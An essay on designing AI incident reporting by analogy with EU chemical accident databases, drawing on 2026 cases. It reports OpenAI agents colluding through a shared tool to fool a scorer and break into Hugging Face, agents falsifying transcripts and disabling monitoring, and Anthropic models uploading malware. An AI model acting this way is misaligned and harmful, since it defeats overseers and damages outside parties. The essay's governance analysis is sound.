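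Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to test tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they noticed traces of each other in a shared software tool and set up a message board there on 8 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately, so hundreds of agents cooperated to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

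| Part | Possible entry | Blank or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Attack began on 11 July 2026; many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July | Start and end both disputable |
| Site | OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers | Two sites on a form designed for one |
| Initiating event | Agents that should have been isolated began to communicate | No suitable code |
| Major occurrence | Agents broke into Hugging Face | "Release" is the nearest code |
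| Substance | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model | No hazard class |
| Quantity | About 700 agents directly involved; about 1,200 on the message board | No unit comparable to tonnes of a chemical |
| Equipment causes | A shared tool let agents communicate | None |
| Human causes | None entered | Individual decisions by staff |
| Organisational causes | Poor isolation; no alarm over earlier warning signs; weaker safeguards than in public products | Why these failings persisted |
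| External causes | An outside test set contained impossible tasks | None |
| Cause of the models' behaviour | Pursuit of a passing score | Whether particular training produced it |
| Effects outside OpenAI | Code run on 41 servers; full control of at least one machine; four private code repositories downloaded | Cost of repairs |
| Effects inside OpenAI | Agents could read 956 stored secrets | Cost of repairs |

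The figures for the effects come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The entry on warning signs is based on The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, which reports that OpenAI teams saw misaligned agent activity in late May and failed to raise the alarm. The technical report concludes that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

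Some of the gaps are easy to fix. The form could allow two sites and add "unauthorised access" to the menu of events. It could also record the number of agents instead of tonnes. That is a poor substitute, since one capable agent might do more damage than 700 weak ones, but two officials could at least agree on the count.

An incident database needs a rule for deciding when an incident starts and ends. An official could date the start of this one to the warning signs in May, the message board on 8 July or the attack on 11 July. The end date is also unclear, because Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were exploiting a weakness in the company's own systems on 19 July. Investigators will look at management if they start in May, but mostly at the agents if they start on 11 July.

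The entry for human causes is blank because of the outside inquiry's terms. Wijk and colleagues studied the models' behaviour, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The period they examined ended on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its start as 7 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June, but say that almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

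The evidence was also imperfect. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and there was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An AI incident form therefore needs a code for evidence altered by the system under investigation. eMARS doesn't need one because a chemical such as chlorine cannot alter a plant's records.

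When causes are coded also matters. In July, the disclosures suggested that the agents had broken in to get the test answers. By the end of August, Wijk and colleagues had concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. An official who coded the motive in July would have prompted other developers to guard their answer keys, but the more useful lesson was about impossible tasks and agents that could talk to one another.

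### Can a code name the cause of a model's behaviour?

Even with every log and a year to read them, investigators might be unable to say why the models were willing to attack an outside company when their own reasoning showed they recognised that this was outside their task. Training adjusts a model's parameters together over many examples, so there may be no faulty part to find. On this view, giving officials a list of causes for a model's behaviour encourages them to invent an explanation.

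The GPT-4o case supports this objection. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI suggested that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, together caused the flattery. A code for any one of those changes would be misleading, and a code for "combination of changes" would be almost useless. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle such questions either, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

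The same problem arises with the internal model in the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained the model to be "highly persistent" and to work with other agents. This is not enough to code the training as the cause, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and the resemblance between the training and the behaviour is only a lead. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out, including whether they can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

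The best reply is that organisational causes can be coded without solving any of this. Investigators can establish that the agents shared a tool, that nobody raised the alarm in May, and that OpenAI was running tests without its usual safeguards. Other developers can immediately check their own systems for the same faults. Chemical accident codes also stop at the level of detail that is useful in practice. The code "corrosion" doesn't explain why one bolt failed and the next one held, but a plant manager can use it to decide what to inspect.

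The form should also record missing logs, but where depends on why they are missing. If nobody was monitoring the agents, that helped the attack continue and is an organisational cause. If the company deleted the logs afterwards, the deletion explains why other fields are blank, but it did not cause the attack.

Relying only on organisational codes is dangerous. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its report contains almost none of the models' own words. If officials could choose only from "poor isolation" and "weak monitoring", every incident would look like a fault in a test environment. The statistics might never show a growing tendency of models to deceive their developers or collude with one another.

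An AI form should therefore have separate codes for what the model did, such as leaving its test environment, cooperating with other agents or falsifying its records. An official can record these actions without claiming to know why the model took them. If the same behaviour appeared in models from several companies, researchers would have reason to examine what those models' training had in common. Any suspected cause in the training could carry the AIID's "potential" label until somebody had tested it.

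Testing a suspected cause is also easier in one way for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can run the same model again with one condition changed, while nobody can repeat an explosion with a different valve. If agents stopped trying to cheat when their tasks were made possible, the impossible tasks were a cause in the ordinary sense, even if nobody understood the model's inner workings. Results might vary between runs, so investigators would need to repeat the test many times.

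### Keeping the evidence and examining it

Reproducing an incident requires the same model, settings and surrounding software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep these and records of what changed in each version, and give investigators secure access in serious cases.

Developers may delete ordinary logs long before an investigation needs them. When that paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it normally stored nothing. A victim who discovered a problem after two months might find the evidence already deleted.

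GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests a default retention period, which a company would extend once an investigation became necessary, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions. Privacy is a strong objection to keeping people's conversations with a chatbot, but a much weaker one to keeping records of a company's internal tests, which need not involve any customer's messages. A strict duty to preserve data could therefore start with internal tests.

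GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's AI rules, unlike Seveso, do not require. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI by invitation, on three visits totalling six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

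A legal right to investigate would ease that pressure, but it could reduce goodwill. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when they raised questions about the data. A company compelled to cooperate might provide only what the law listed. The duty to preserve specified records is therefore probably the more urgent of GovAI's two proposals, because without it even an independent investigator with full legal powers could find very few records to examine.

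The form could be filled in as evidence becomes available. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, while its review was still under way, and the two full reports appeared on 26 August. A developer could report what it knew about contribution and identity within days and leave the cause codes blank. The investigating authority would then fill in the codes within a year, as under Seveso, and give a reason for any still marked "not known".

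## Publishing lessons without naming the site

People at other plants can learn from the anonymous individual reports in eMARS and from short bulletins in which MAHB's analysts compare similar accidents and draw out the lessons. MAHB publishes at least one bulletin a year. The Joint Research Centre lists 17 numbered issues and two special issues from the pandemic, on themes such as hydrogen, contractors and corrosion in refineries. Some are available in other languages, including Dutch, Georgian and Arabic.

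### What a bulletin contains

Issue 17, the Joint Research Centre's *Learning from accidents in waste management facilities* (2024), draws on 85 events from 1989 to 2022, which killed at least 16 people. It describes five of them in detail. In one, a technician at a hazardous waste plant emptied containers labelled "acid" into a tank, and yellowish smoke that smelled of chlorine came out of the vents. The containers held an alkaline product. A sales representative at the plant and the company that produced the waste had agreed to mislabel it because the paperwork for accepting it was late. The technician had measured the liquid's pH as 9, which is alkaline, but had not noticed that this contradicted the label. About 125 people had to stay indoors for three hours.

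After each case or pair of cases, the analysts set out what others should do. Here, they advise plants to keep any delivery that doesn't match its papers in a separate area until someone identifies it. They also found that, of all 85 events, mixing incompatible waste started 32 and poor operating procedures contributed to 66.

The bulletin ends with 11 sets of checklist questions, including whether the plant has a monitored quarantine area for rejected deliveries and whether the findings of incident investigations reach every level of management. A plant manager can work through the list in an afternoon, and an inspector can take it on a visit.

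Answering the checklist is voluntary, but operators have a legal reason to read it. Weibull, Fredstrom and Wood (2020), in *Learning lessons from accidents*, explain that Seveso III added a duty to review past accidents involving the same substances and processes. The safety report, which larger sites submit to the authority, must describe the measures the operator has taken to prevent such accidents.

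The analysts choose the lessons they find most interesting and warn that full details of an accident are often missing. The Joint Research Centre's *Learning from incidents in warehouses* (2022) leaves out accidents with too little information. Information is lacking partly because fires often destroy the evidence, so the report may omit some of the most destructive accidents.

### The case for anonymity, and against it

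The European Commission withholds names and locations partly because it fears that blame would make reports less honest. It also wants to stop people using the database to criticise companies or countries, or to support legal proceedings. The national authority still knows which site had the accident, so anonymity does not protect an operator from its regulator.

Leaving out the site's name weakens accountability to the public. A family living beside a chemical plant cannot use eMARS to find out whether the plant has had a major accident, and the basic information that every Seveso site must publish does not include its accident history. A trade union or journalist cannot check whether one company keeps having the same kind of accident. Local knowledge is also lost, because a firefighter who remembers that the access road was blocked during an accident cannot tell which report to correct.

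In practice, the anonymity is only partial. The waste bulletin names the Currenta plant in Leverkusen, Germany, where an explosion killed seven employees in 2021. Four of the bulletin's five detailed cases come from ARIA, a database run by the French accident bureau BARPI, which names places more readily. BARPI's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2023) gives the town, Saint-Chamas, in the title of a case about a fire in an illegal waste warehouse. France still collects and publishes accident reports, so naming the town has evidently not stopped reporting there. It's harder to know whether French operators would report more frankly if the town were kept secret.

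The Commission's argument is plausible but largely untested. Countries must report major accidents, so blame would probably affect how much they disclose about bad management more than whether they report at all.

### Slow reports, uneven lessons

Completing an eMARS record takes three years on average, but much longer in cases with substantial litigation. The Commission therefore warns users not to rely on the annual statistics for the latest three years.

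The reports vary even more in depth than in timing. *Underlying Causes and Level of Learning from Accidents* (2010) re-examined every accident in the database up to mid-2007 and found up to three times as many underlying causes as the original reports had given. It rated the level of learning as "in general rather low". In 2011 MAHB stopped publishing reports that contained no lessons. Wood (2018), in *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, studied 108 reports on events from 2011 to 2017. The lessons in 42 per cent of them were purely technical, and only 17 per cent dealt with organisational matters such as staffing or safety culture.

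One reason, according to Weibull and colleagues, is that some inspectors have to report accidents to the Commission without enough training in analysing causes. A better form can help. Wood found that Finland's reports identified the most warning signs of deeper problems, apparently because its officials used a template that prompted them to look for such signs. An AI database could adopt a similar template at almost no cost.

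### Do the accident figures show that lessons work?

The European Commission's 2025 report lists 87 published events for 2019 to 2022: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other. It records 40 deaths, all but one on site, and 155 injuries. On-site damage reached at least €2 million in 35 accidents. Across about 11,000 establishments, 62 major accidents in four years is roughly one a year for every 700 sites. The Commission calls the data "evidence" that the directive contributes significantly to keeping accidents rare.

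The figures are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The Commission says major accidents fell from an average of just under 30 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 22 a year in this period. But 22 is the yearly average for all 87 events over the four years, including near misses. The 62 major accidents average 15.5 a year.

Many reports were probably missing from that lower number, so it isn't good evidence of an even greater success. The Commission's chart shows 24 major accidents in 2021 and only six in 2022, but according to a footnote, the data exclude unfinished reports and accidents still under investigation. Wood's *Understanding our chemical accident risks* gives an average of 33 major accidents a year for 2014 to 2018. That figure seems to include reports still awaiting publication, and probably British accidents too, so comparing it with 15.5 would exaggerate any improvement.

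The death counts in the Commission's report are also inconsistent. The text gives 40, but the yearly figures in the chart total 24. The chart shows no deaths in 2021, the year of the Leverkusen explosion.

Even with perfect counts, researchers could not separate the effect of published lessons from the effects of inspections and the directive's other duties. A fairer test would compare how the frequency of one type of accident changed after a bulletin covered it with how the frequency of types no bulletin had covered changed over the same period. With so few accidents a year spread over so many types, this might take decades.

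In January 2021 MAHB used a special pandemic issue of its bulletin to warn about oxygen fires in hospitals treating Covid-19 patients. Wood counted 18 more such incidents in the following months, mostly in developing countries, and 11 were fatal. These incidents are hardly a reason to fault the bulletin, since many of those hospitals had probably never seen it. In April, after MAHB's parent body intervened, the World Health Organization added advice on oxygen risks to its guidance and training. This small piece of evidence suggests that the lesson was most likely to reach hospitals through an organisation whose guidance they already followed.

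### Would anonymity and delay work for AI?

If a report describes a chlorine leak at an unnamed EU site, the site could be any of thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies developing the most advanced models. Removing the company's name from an AI incident report would do little to hide its identity, because the date and the kind of product would often reveal it.

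A chemical accident report can name chlorine without revealing the site, because many sites use it. But an AI incident report has to name the model so that engineers can check whether they have the same one, and the model's name identifies the company that made it.

Anonymity would work better for businesses that use AI than for the leading developers. If hundreds of hospitals run the same program, a report can name the program without identifying the hospital. For the leading developers, pooling several cases is the best available cover. A bulletin could say that three developers had found an open internet connection in a test environment they believed was closed. This would not identify any of them with certainty, and all five leading developers could check their own test environments for the same problem.

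The delay is a simpler obstacle. Anthropic's September 2026 study of its own incidents compared 11 production models going back to the Claude 4 generation, released in May 2025. At eMARS's usual pace, a report on a failure in one of the oldest models would appear in 2028, when lessons about that model's behaviour could be useless. Lessons about organisation last longer, because a company can misconfigure a test environment whichever model it is testing.

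Publication can also help attackers. In theory a saboteur could learn from the waste bulletin which chemicals are dangerous to mix, but he would still have to get into a plant and reach the tank. Someone who reads how to get past a model's safeguards can try it from anywhere, on every copy of the model, within minutes. The attacker's advantage lasts until developers fix the weakness, and if the model's weights are public, nobody can be sure that every copy gets the fix.

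Leaving detail out of an incident report does not always make it safer to publish. When Anthropic described how hackers had used Claude Code for espionage, it explained their general approach but left out the technical traces that other organisations could have used to look for the same intruders. Defenders had little to search for, though a capable attacker could still learn from the account. A better rule would be to publish what defenders need to check their systems and withhold the working steps of the attack until the fix is in place.

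### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic first disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests set up by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth case, from January, and tried to explain the models' behaviour. It is probably the closest any AI developer came that year to publishing a lessons-learned bulletin about its own failures, so its differences from MAHB's bulletins are informative.

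| | MAHB's waste bulletin | Anthropic's September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the content | Analysts at a public body | The company whose models did the damage |
| Evidence | Reports and open sources on 85 events | Internal records and experiments, mainly on three incidents |
| Names | Most sites unnamed | Anthropic and its models named; companies attacked unnamed |
| Speed | Two years after the latest event | About eight months after the January incident |
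| Left out | Details missing from the original reports | A separate incident that British government testers had reported; a full analysis of the January case |
| Main audience | Operators, regulators and waste producers | The public and other researchers; most of the planned changes are Anthropic's own |
| Duty on others to respond | Larger Seveso sites must review similar accidents | None |

Anthropic's document is much more detailed than a bulletin can be. In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of programming code, while repeatedly reasoning that it was inside a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company then withdrew its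 July explanation, which had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The company found no single root cause, but it concluded that it had been wrong to remove some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Early evidence had suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and staff preferred using the version trained without them. Only someone inside the company could have written this lesson, and any developer may face the same trade-off.

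The weakness is that Anthropic decided what to investigate and what to disclose. It released the full record of the PyPI incident so that others could check its analysis, but not of the other three. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wider set of records.

How much of METR's findings the public will see depends on the terms. In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help rival developers. That assessment concerned the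 pace of AI research, not an incident. But a safety lesson may also reveal how a company trains its models, and the people who most need the lesson work for its competitors.

No other developer had to respond to Anthropic's assessment, but the assessment itself shows that developers sometimes learn from one another voluntarily. Within two months of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had built a simplified copy of it, including a message board where earlier agents had left instructions, and tested its own models there. None of its production models attacked, but a version deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This was far quicker than anything in the chemical system, and Anthropic could do it because OpenAI and others had published enough detail to copy.

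### Candour in court

When a company admits that it chose a more convenient version of a model and now regrets it, engineers can learn from the admission, and anyone suing the company can use it as evidence. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety practices. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how the company works, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

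*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack.

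The suit gives other companies a reason to publish less, but the complaint also supports publishing more. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Disclosing all of them would have given the state more evidence of carelessness but less evidence of deception. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, so it is too early to say which kind of evidence leads to greater liability.

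Sharing lessons directly with competitors also carries an antitrust risk. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers filed a suit on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders entered into an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

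Warning a rival about a faulty test environment is very different from agreeing to slow down, and Altman's view seems right for simple warnings. The distinction is less clear if several companies hear the warning and jointly decide to postpone a model. Even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers insist on attending every technical call, and engineers will then say less.

### Protecting the report

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for liability for severe harms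 with "no blanket safe harbor", because liability makes the other duties effective.

These positions are compatible if the law protects only the confidential report and still lets courts see the logs. The developer would lose the protection if it reported late or left out incidents it knew about. A developer that reported 27 incidents and withheld 50 more would be worse off than one that reported them all.

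A safe harbour for confidential reports would not have blocked the parts of California's case that rely on OpenAI's public statements. Published lessons are harder to protect than confidential reports because, even if a judge excludes a document from a trial, a lawyer who has read it knows which records to ask for.

GovAI is right to suggest a pilot, because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose. Starting with near misses would be sensible, since they have no victims who would lose a source of evidence. If the pilot produced only the same bland reports that companies already publish, the government could end it having conceded little.

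### A quick warning and a slower lesson

The three-year delay in eMARS comes from trying to publish a finished account. MAHB's oxygen special was quicker because the analysts used media reports and did not wait for official investigations to end. An AI incident reporting system could explicitly separate alerts from lessons, sending a confidential alert within days and publishing a lesson some months later.

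The alert could be very short, describing what happened, how to check for the same fault, and which facts were still uncertain. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it might have included advice for developers to check their shared software tools for hidden message boards. It would not need to include the attack itself or explain how OpenAI had trained the models, which should ease both the security and commercial objections.

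The alert should leave causes for later. Anthropic reversed its account of the models' motives within six weeks, and it corrected two factual details in the September assessment a day or so after publishing it.

Deciding who receives an alert is harder than writing it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses timely notice to "the right sets of actors". A fault in a test environment might concern five developers and a few evaluation companies. A flaw in a model built into thousands of products could concern so many firms that the alert would soon leak, so the developer should probably repair the model first and tell everyone afterwards.

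A public office should send the alerts, and each company should decide separately what to do about them. Competitors would not be making an agreement, so the antitrust risk ought to be smaller than in a private meeting. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A page of guidance confirming that such alerts are lawful might be enough.

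Confidential alerts could easily replace public disclosure, so the second stage, publication, needs a fixed date. Six months after the alert seems reasonable, with an extension for details that attackers could still use. Somebody other than the company should write the lesson. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. Court cases should not delay publication by default, as they can in eMARS, because the lessons from the most serious incidents would then come out last.

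### Checking that others fix the fault

GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and regulators to confirm that developers carry out the plan and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The EU's AI rules do not routinely require lessons to be shared with other developers. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* goes further, proposing that a government agency be able to require all relevant AI providers to improve their defences after an incident.

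That power might be justified when the fault is clear and dangerous, such as a known hole in widely used test software. It would be risky when the explanation is still changing. An order based on Anthropic's July account would have required developers to configure their test environments properly, which was good advice but would not have addressed the models' recklessness.

A lighter duty could follow the model of Seveso's safety report. Each large developer would have to state, by a fixed date, whether a published lesson applied to its systems and what it had done in response. It could decline to act if it gave a reason. An inspector or outside evaluator would then test a sample of the answers. MAHB's checklists would suit this well, because somebody can verify the answer to a question such as "can agents in separate tests write to the same storage?"

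In at least 13 of the waste bulletin's 85 cases, according to the Joint Research Centre, the operator had already had a similar event and had not analysed it or dealt with its root causes. If companies can fail to learn from their own accidents, publishing accounts of other companies' accidents is unlikely to be enough, which is a good argument for checking that companies act on the lessons.

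## Harms that build up without a single event

Every eMARS report describes something that happened at one site on one date. Some of the harm that AI may be doing can't be traced to an event like that. If a chatbot agrees with its users too readily, a few of them may become slightly more deluded each week. Over a year, the chatbot could hurt more people than most of the incidents in the public databases did. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning low-level harm that continues across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate.

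| Kind of case | Chemical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A tank leaks chlorine and six workers go to hospital | A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and the user takes it |
| Near miss | The tank's valve fails while the tank is empty | A pharmacist refuses to supply the dose |
| Series of linked accidents | The same type of valve fails at five plants | After a faulty update, the chatbot gives the same advice to five users, who all fall ill |
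| Standing condition | A chimney releases a little irritating gas all year, and asthma in the town becomes slightly more common | A chatbot flatters its users, and delusions become slightly more common among them |

An investigator could list every event in a linked series and identify each one's date and victim, but for a standing condition she can only estimate how many extra people suffered because of it. A standing condition also differs from an AI hazard, as the OECD defines it, because the harm is already happening.

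Such harms can be diffuse, non-physical or delayed, and people who discuss them often treat these three properties as one. A harm is diffuse if it does a little damage to each of many people, non-physical if it consists of distress, deception or lost rights, and delayed if it appears long after its cause. Each property can occur without the others. A driver-assistance system that brakes too sharply and bruises thousands of passengers does diffuse harm that is physical and immediate. If an AI background check wrongly reports that a job applicant has a criminal record, and the applicant loses the offer the same day, the harm is non-physical, but it is immediate and affects one person. An AI system that misses a tumour on a scan does delayed harm that is physical and affects one patient.

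An accident database can handle the invented criminal record and the missed tumour, because Seveso's definition of a major accident already covers delayed danger and a form can easily include a field for lost rights. The bruised passengers are harder to record because no single case is serious enough to report. An ongoing condition is harder still, because there may be no separate cases to record.

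### How the EU records routine pollution

Accident reporting misses diffuse harm from chemicals too. Under Annex VI, a country must report an accident that releases 1.25 tonnes of chlorine, but not the release of the same amount through a plant's chimney over a year of normal running.

The EU deals with routine pollution under a separate law. The European Environment Agency keeps the two kinds of record apart as well, on an industrial portal with one subsite for emissions and another for safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024) sets out new rules for the emissions side, which apply from the reporting year 2027. They work roughly like this:

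1. The operator adds up how much of each listed pollutant its installation released during the calendar year. Routine and accidental releases both count, so a leak can appear here as well as in eMARS.
2. The operator measures the amount if it can, calculates it if measurement is impracticable, and estimates it only as a last resort.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the operator reports it to the national authority. The list reproduced by EU Monitor gives the thresholds in kilograms a year, separately for air, water and land.
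4. The operator also reports how much it produced and how many hours it ran.
5. The authority checks the quality of the data, and the country reports it within 11 months of the end of the year.

Anyone can then search at least ten years of results by site, operator or parent company. Readers can use the production figures to tell whether a steel plant's emissions doubled because it made twice as much steel or because it emitted more per tonne.

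| | eMARS | Emissions portal | Possible AI register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | An accident or near miss | One installation's releases over a year | One product's harmful outputs over three months |
| What requires a report | The event's consequences, or the amount released | A yearly amount above a threshold | A product with more than a set number of users |
| Company named to the public | No | Yes | Yes |
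| Causes and lessons | Yes | No | No |

Unlike eMARS, emissions reporting names companies publicly. Operators can report a figure in kilograms without admitting a mistake, so they have less reason to be evasive about it than about an explosion. The same would probably be true of a table showing how often each company's chatbot gives a certain kind of bad answer. The emissions law already has confidentiality rules for production figures, and similar rules could help if AI companies object that their user numbers might be commercially sensitive.

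### What would an AI company measure?

Emissions reporting depends on an agreed list of pollutants and on instruments that a regulator can check. Scientists also have separate evidence about what many of these pollutants do to people. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of a pollutant, and choosing one is difficult.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, so those percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. Gomez and colleagues describe a figure of about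 500,000 as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, but the 0.07 per cent does not include the suicide estimate.

These figures are from October 2025, and OpenAI seems not to have published newer ones. The number of people may well be higher now, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use is spreading and deepening.

Neither percentage measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. As OpenAI points out, mental illness exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are mentally ill. A user's distress may have begun before they opened the app, which makes its cause harder to identify than the source of sulphur dioxide from a plant's chimney.

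The closer equivalent of an emission is what the model produces, such as a reply that encourages a delusion. OpenAI also measures this, and estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent, but it did not give the rate before or after. The emissions law requires a factory owner to report the tonnes emitted, so a percentage cut alone would not satisfy it.

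Emissions reporting is also weak on diffuse sources, and AI incident reporting would be too. The EU regulation defines these as many small or scattered sources from which collecting individual reports would be impractical, and the portal includes data on them only where it is available. People who download a model and run it at home are a diffuse source, and no operator could count their outputs.

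Emissions reporting is a better model than eMARS for harms that build up without a single event, because known companies report a figure regularly, whether or not an event has occurred. But the figure shows only how much harm a product may be doing, not why, so someone would still have to investigate a high figure.

### Adding up small incidents

Some diffuse harms consist of separate incidents that can simply be added together. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 on their five-level severity scale, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. Assessing incidents one at a time would miss the pattern. Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for having no provision for combining incidents, and the AI Act for mentioning risks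 that spread "at scale" without saying how to detect a pattern.

The combined score of 4 or 5 is uncertain. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users each scored 3 in several categories and no higher in any. The scale has no method for combining different harms, such as distress and loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues still consider both cases severe, citing the response of regulators, and would raise the score when the victims are children or when a user already has psychosis.

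EU financial law has a working rule for combining incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) fills in the details of DORA. It treats recurring incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

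Suppose a fault in a bank's payment service overcharges 60,000 of its two million customers in March and costs the bank €60,000. In June the same fault overcharges 60,000 others at the same cost. Neither incident exceeds DORA's thresholds of 100,000 clients and €100,000, but together they exceed both. If the service is critical, the bank must report them as a single major incident, and the European Union's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) requires it to aggregate the information. The bank must check for such patterns every month. The European Union's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) applies almost the same test under its cybersecurity rules.

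A similar rule would have caught the Grok images quickly. At the peak rate, users would have made 100,000 of them in about 15 hours. But companies can only combine small incidents that they have recorded, and the European Commission's draft guidance confirms that the AI Act contains no duty to report a mere "incident". DORA also applies its test within a single firm, so a flaw shared by several firms' chatbots might never count as a major incident at any one firm.

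The AI Act has one category for collective harm, the widespread infringement. Under the draft guidance, this can cover an unlawful practice by the same operator that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. A program that illegally rejected older job applicants in France, Spain and Poland might qualify, but a chatbot that made people lonelier without breaking any law would not.

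### A trigger based on change

Combining incidents works badly when the harm doesn't divide into separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues found it impossible to say for a single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Their framework escalated the case of psychological harm only after they had treated the conversations as one cluster. But because the harm was continuous and worldwide, it would always meet the framework's tests for crossing borders. A permanent alert would be useless, but turning it off would hide a serious risk.

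One proposal is to borrow a method from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud all the time, so they monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would similarly report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

Suppose a regulator applies this to a chatbot. Each week the company counts the users who received at least one reply that encouraged a delusion. The baseline is 100 per million users and the tolerance is 20 per cent, so the company must report any week in which the rate exceeds 120 per million.

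| Week | Active users | Users who received such a reply | Rate per million | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | No |
| 2 | 110 million | 11,550 | 105 | No |
| 3 | 125 million | 14,500 | 116 | No |
| 4 | 125 million | 15,250 | 122 | Yes |

By week 3 the count has risen by 45 per cent, mostly because of new users, while the rate has risen by only 16 per cent. In week 4 the company exceeds the limit, which is 15,000 people for 125 million users.

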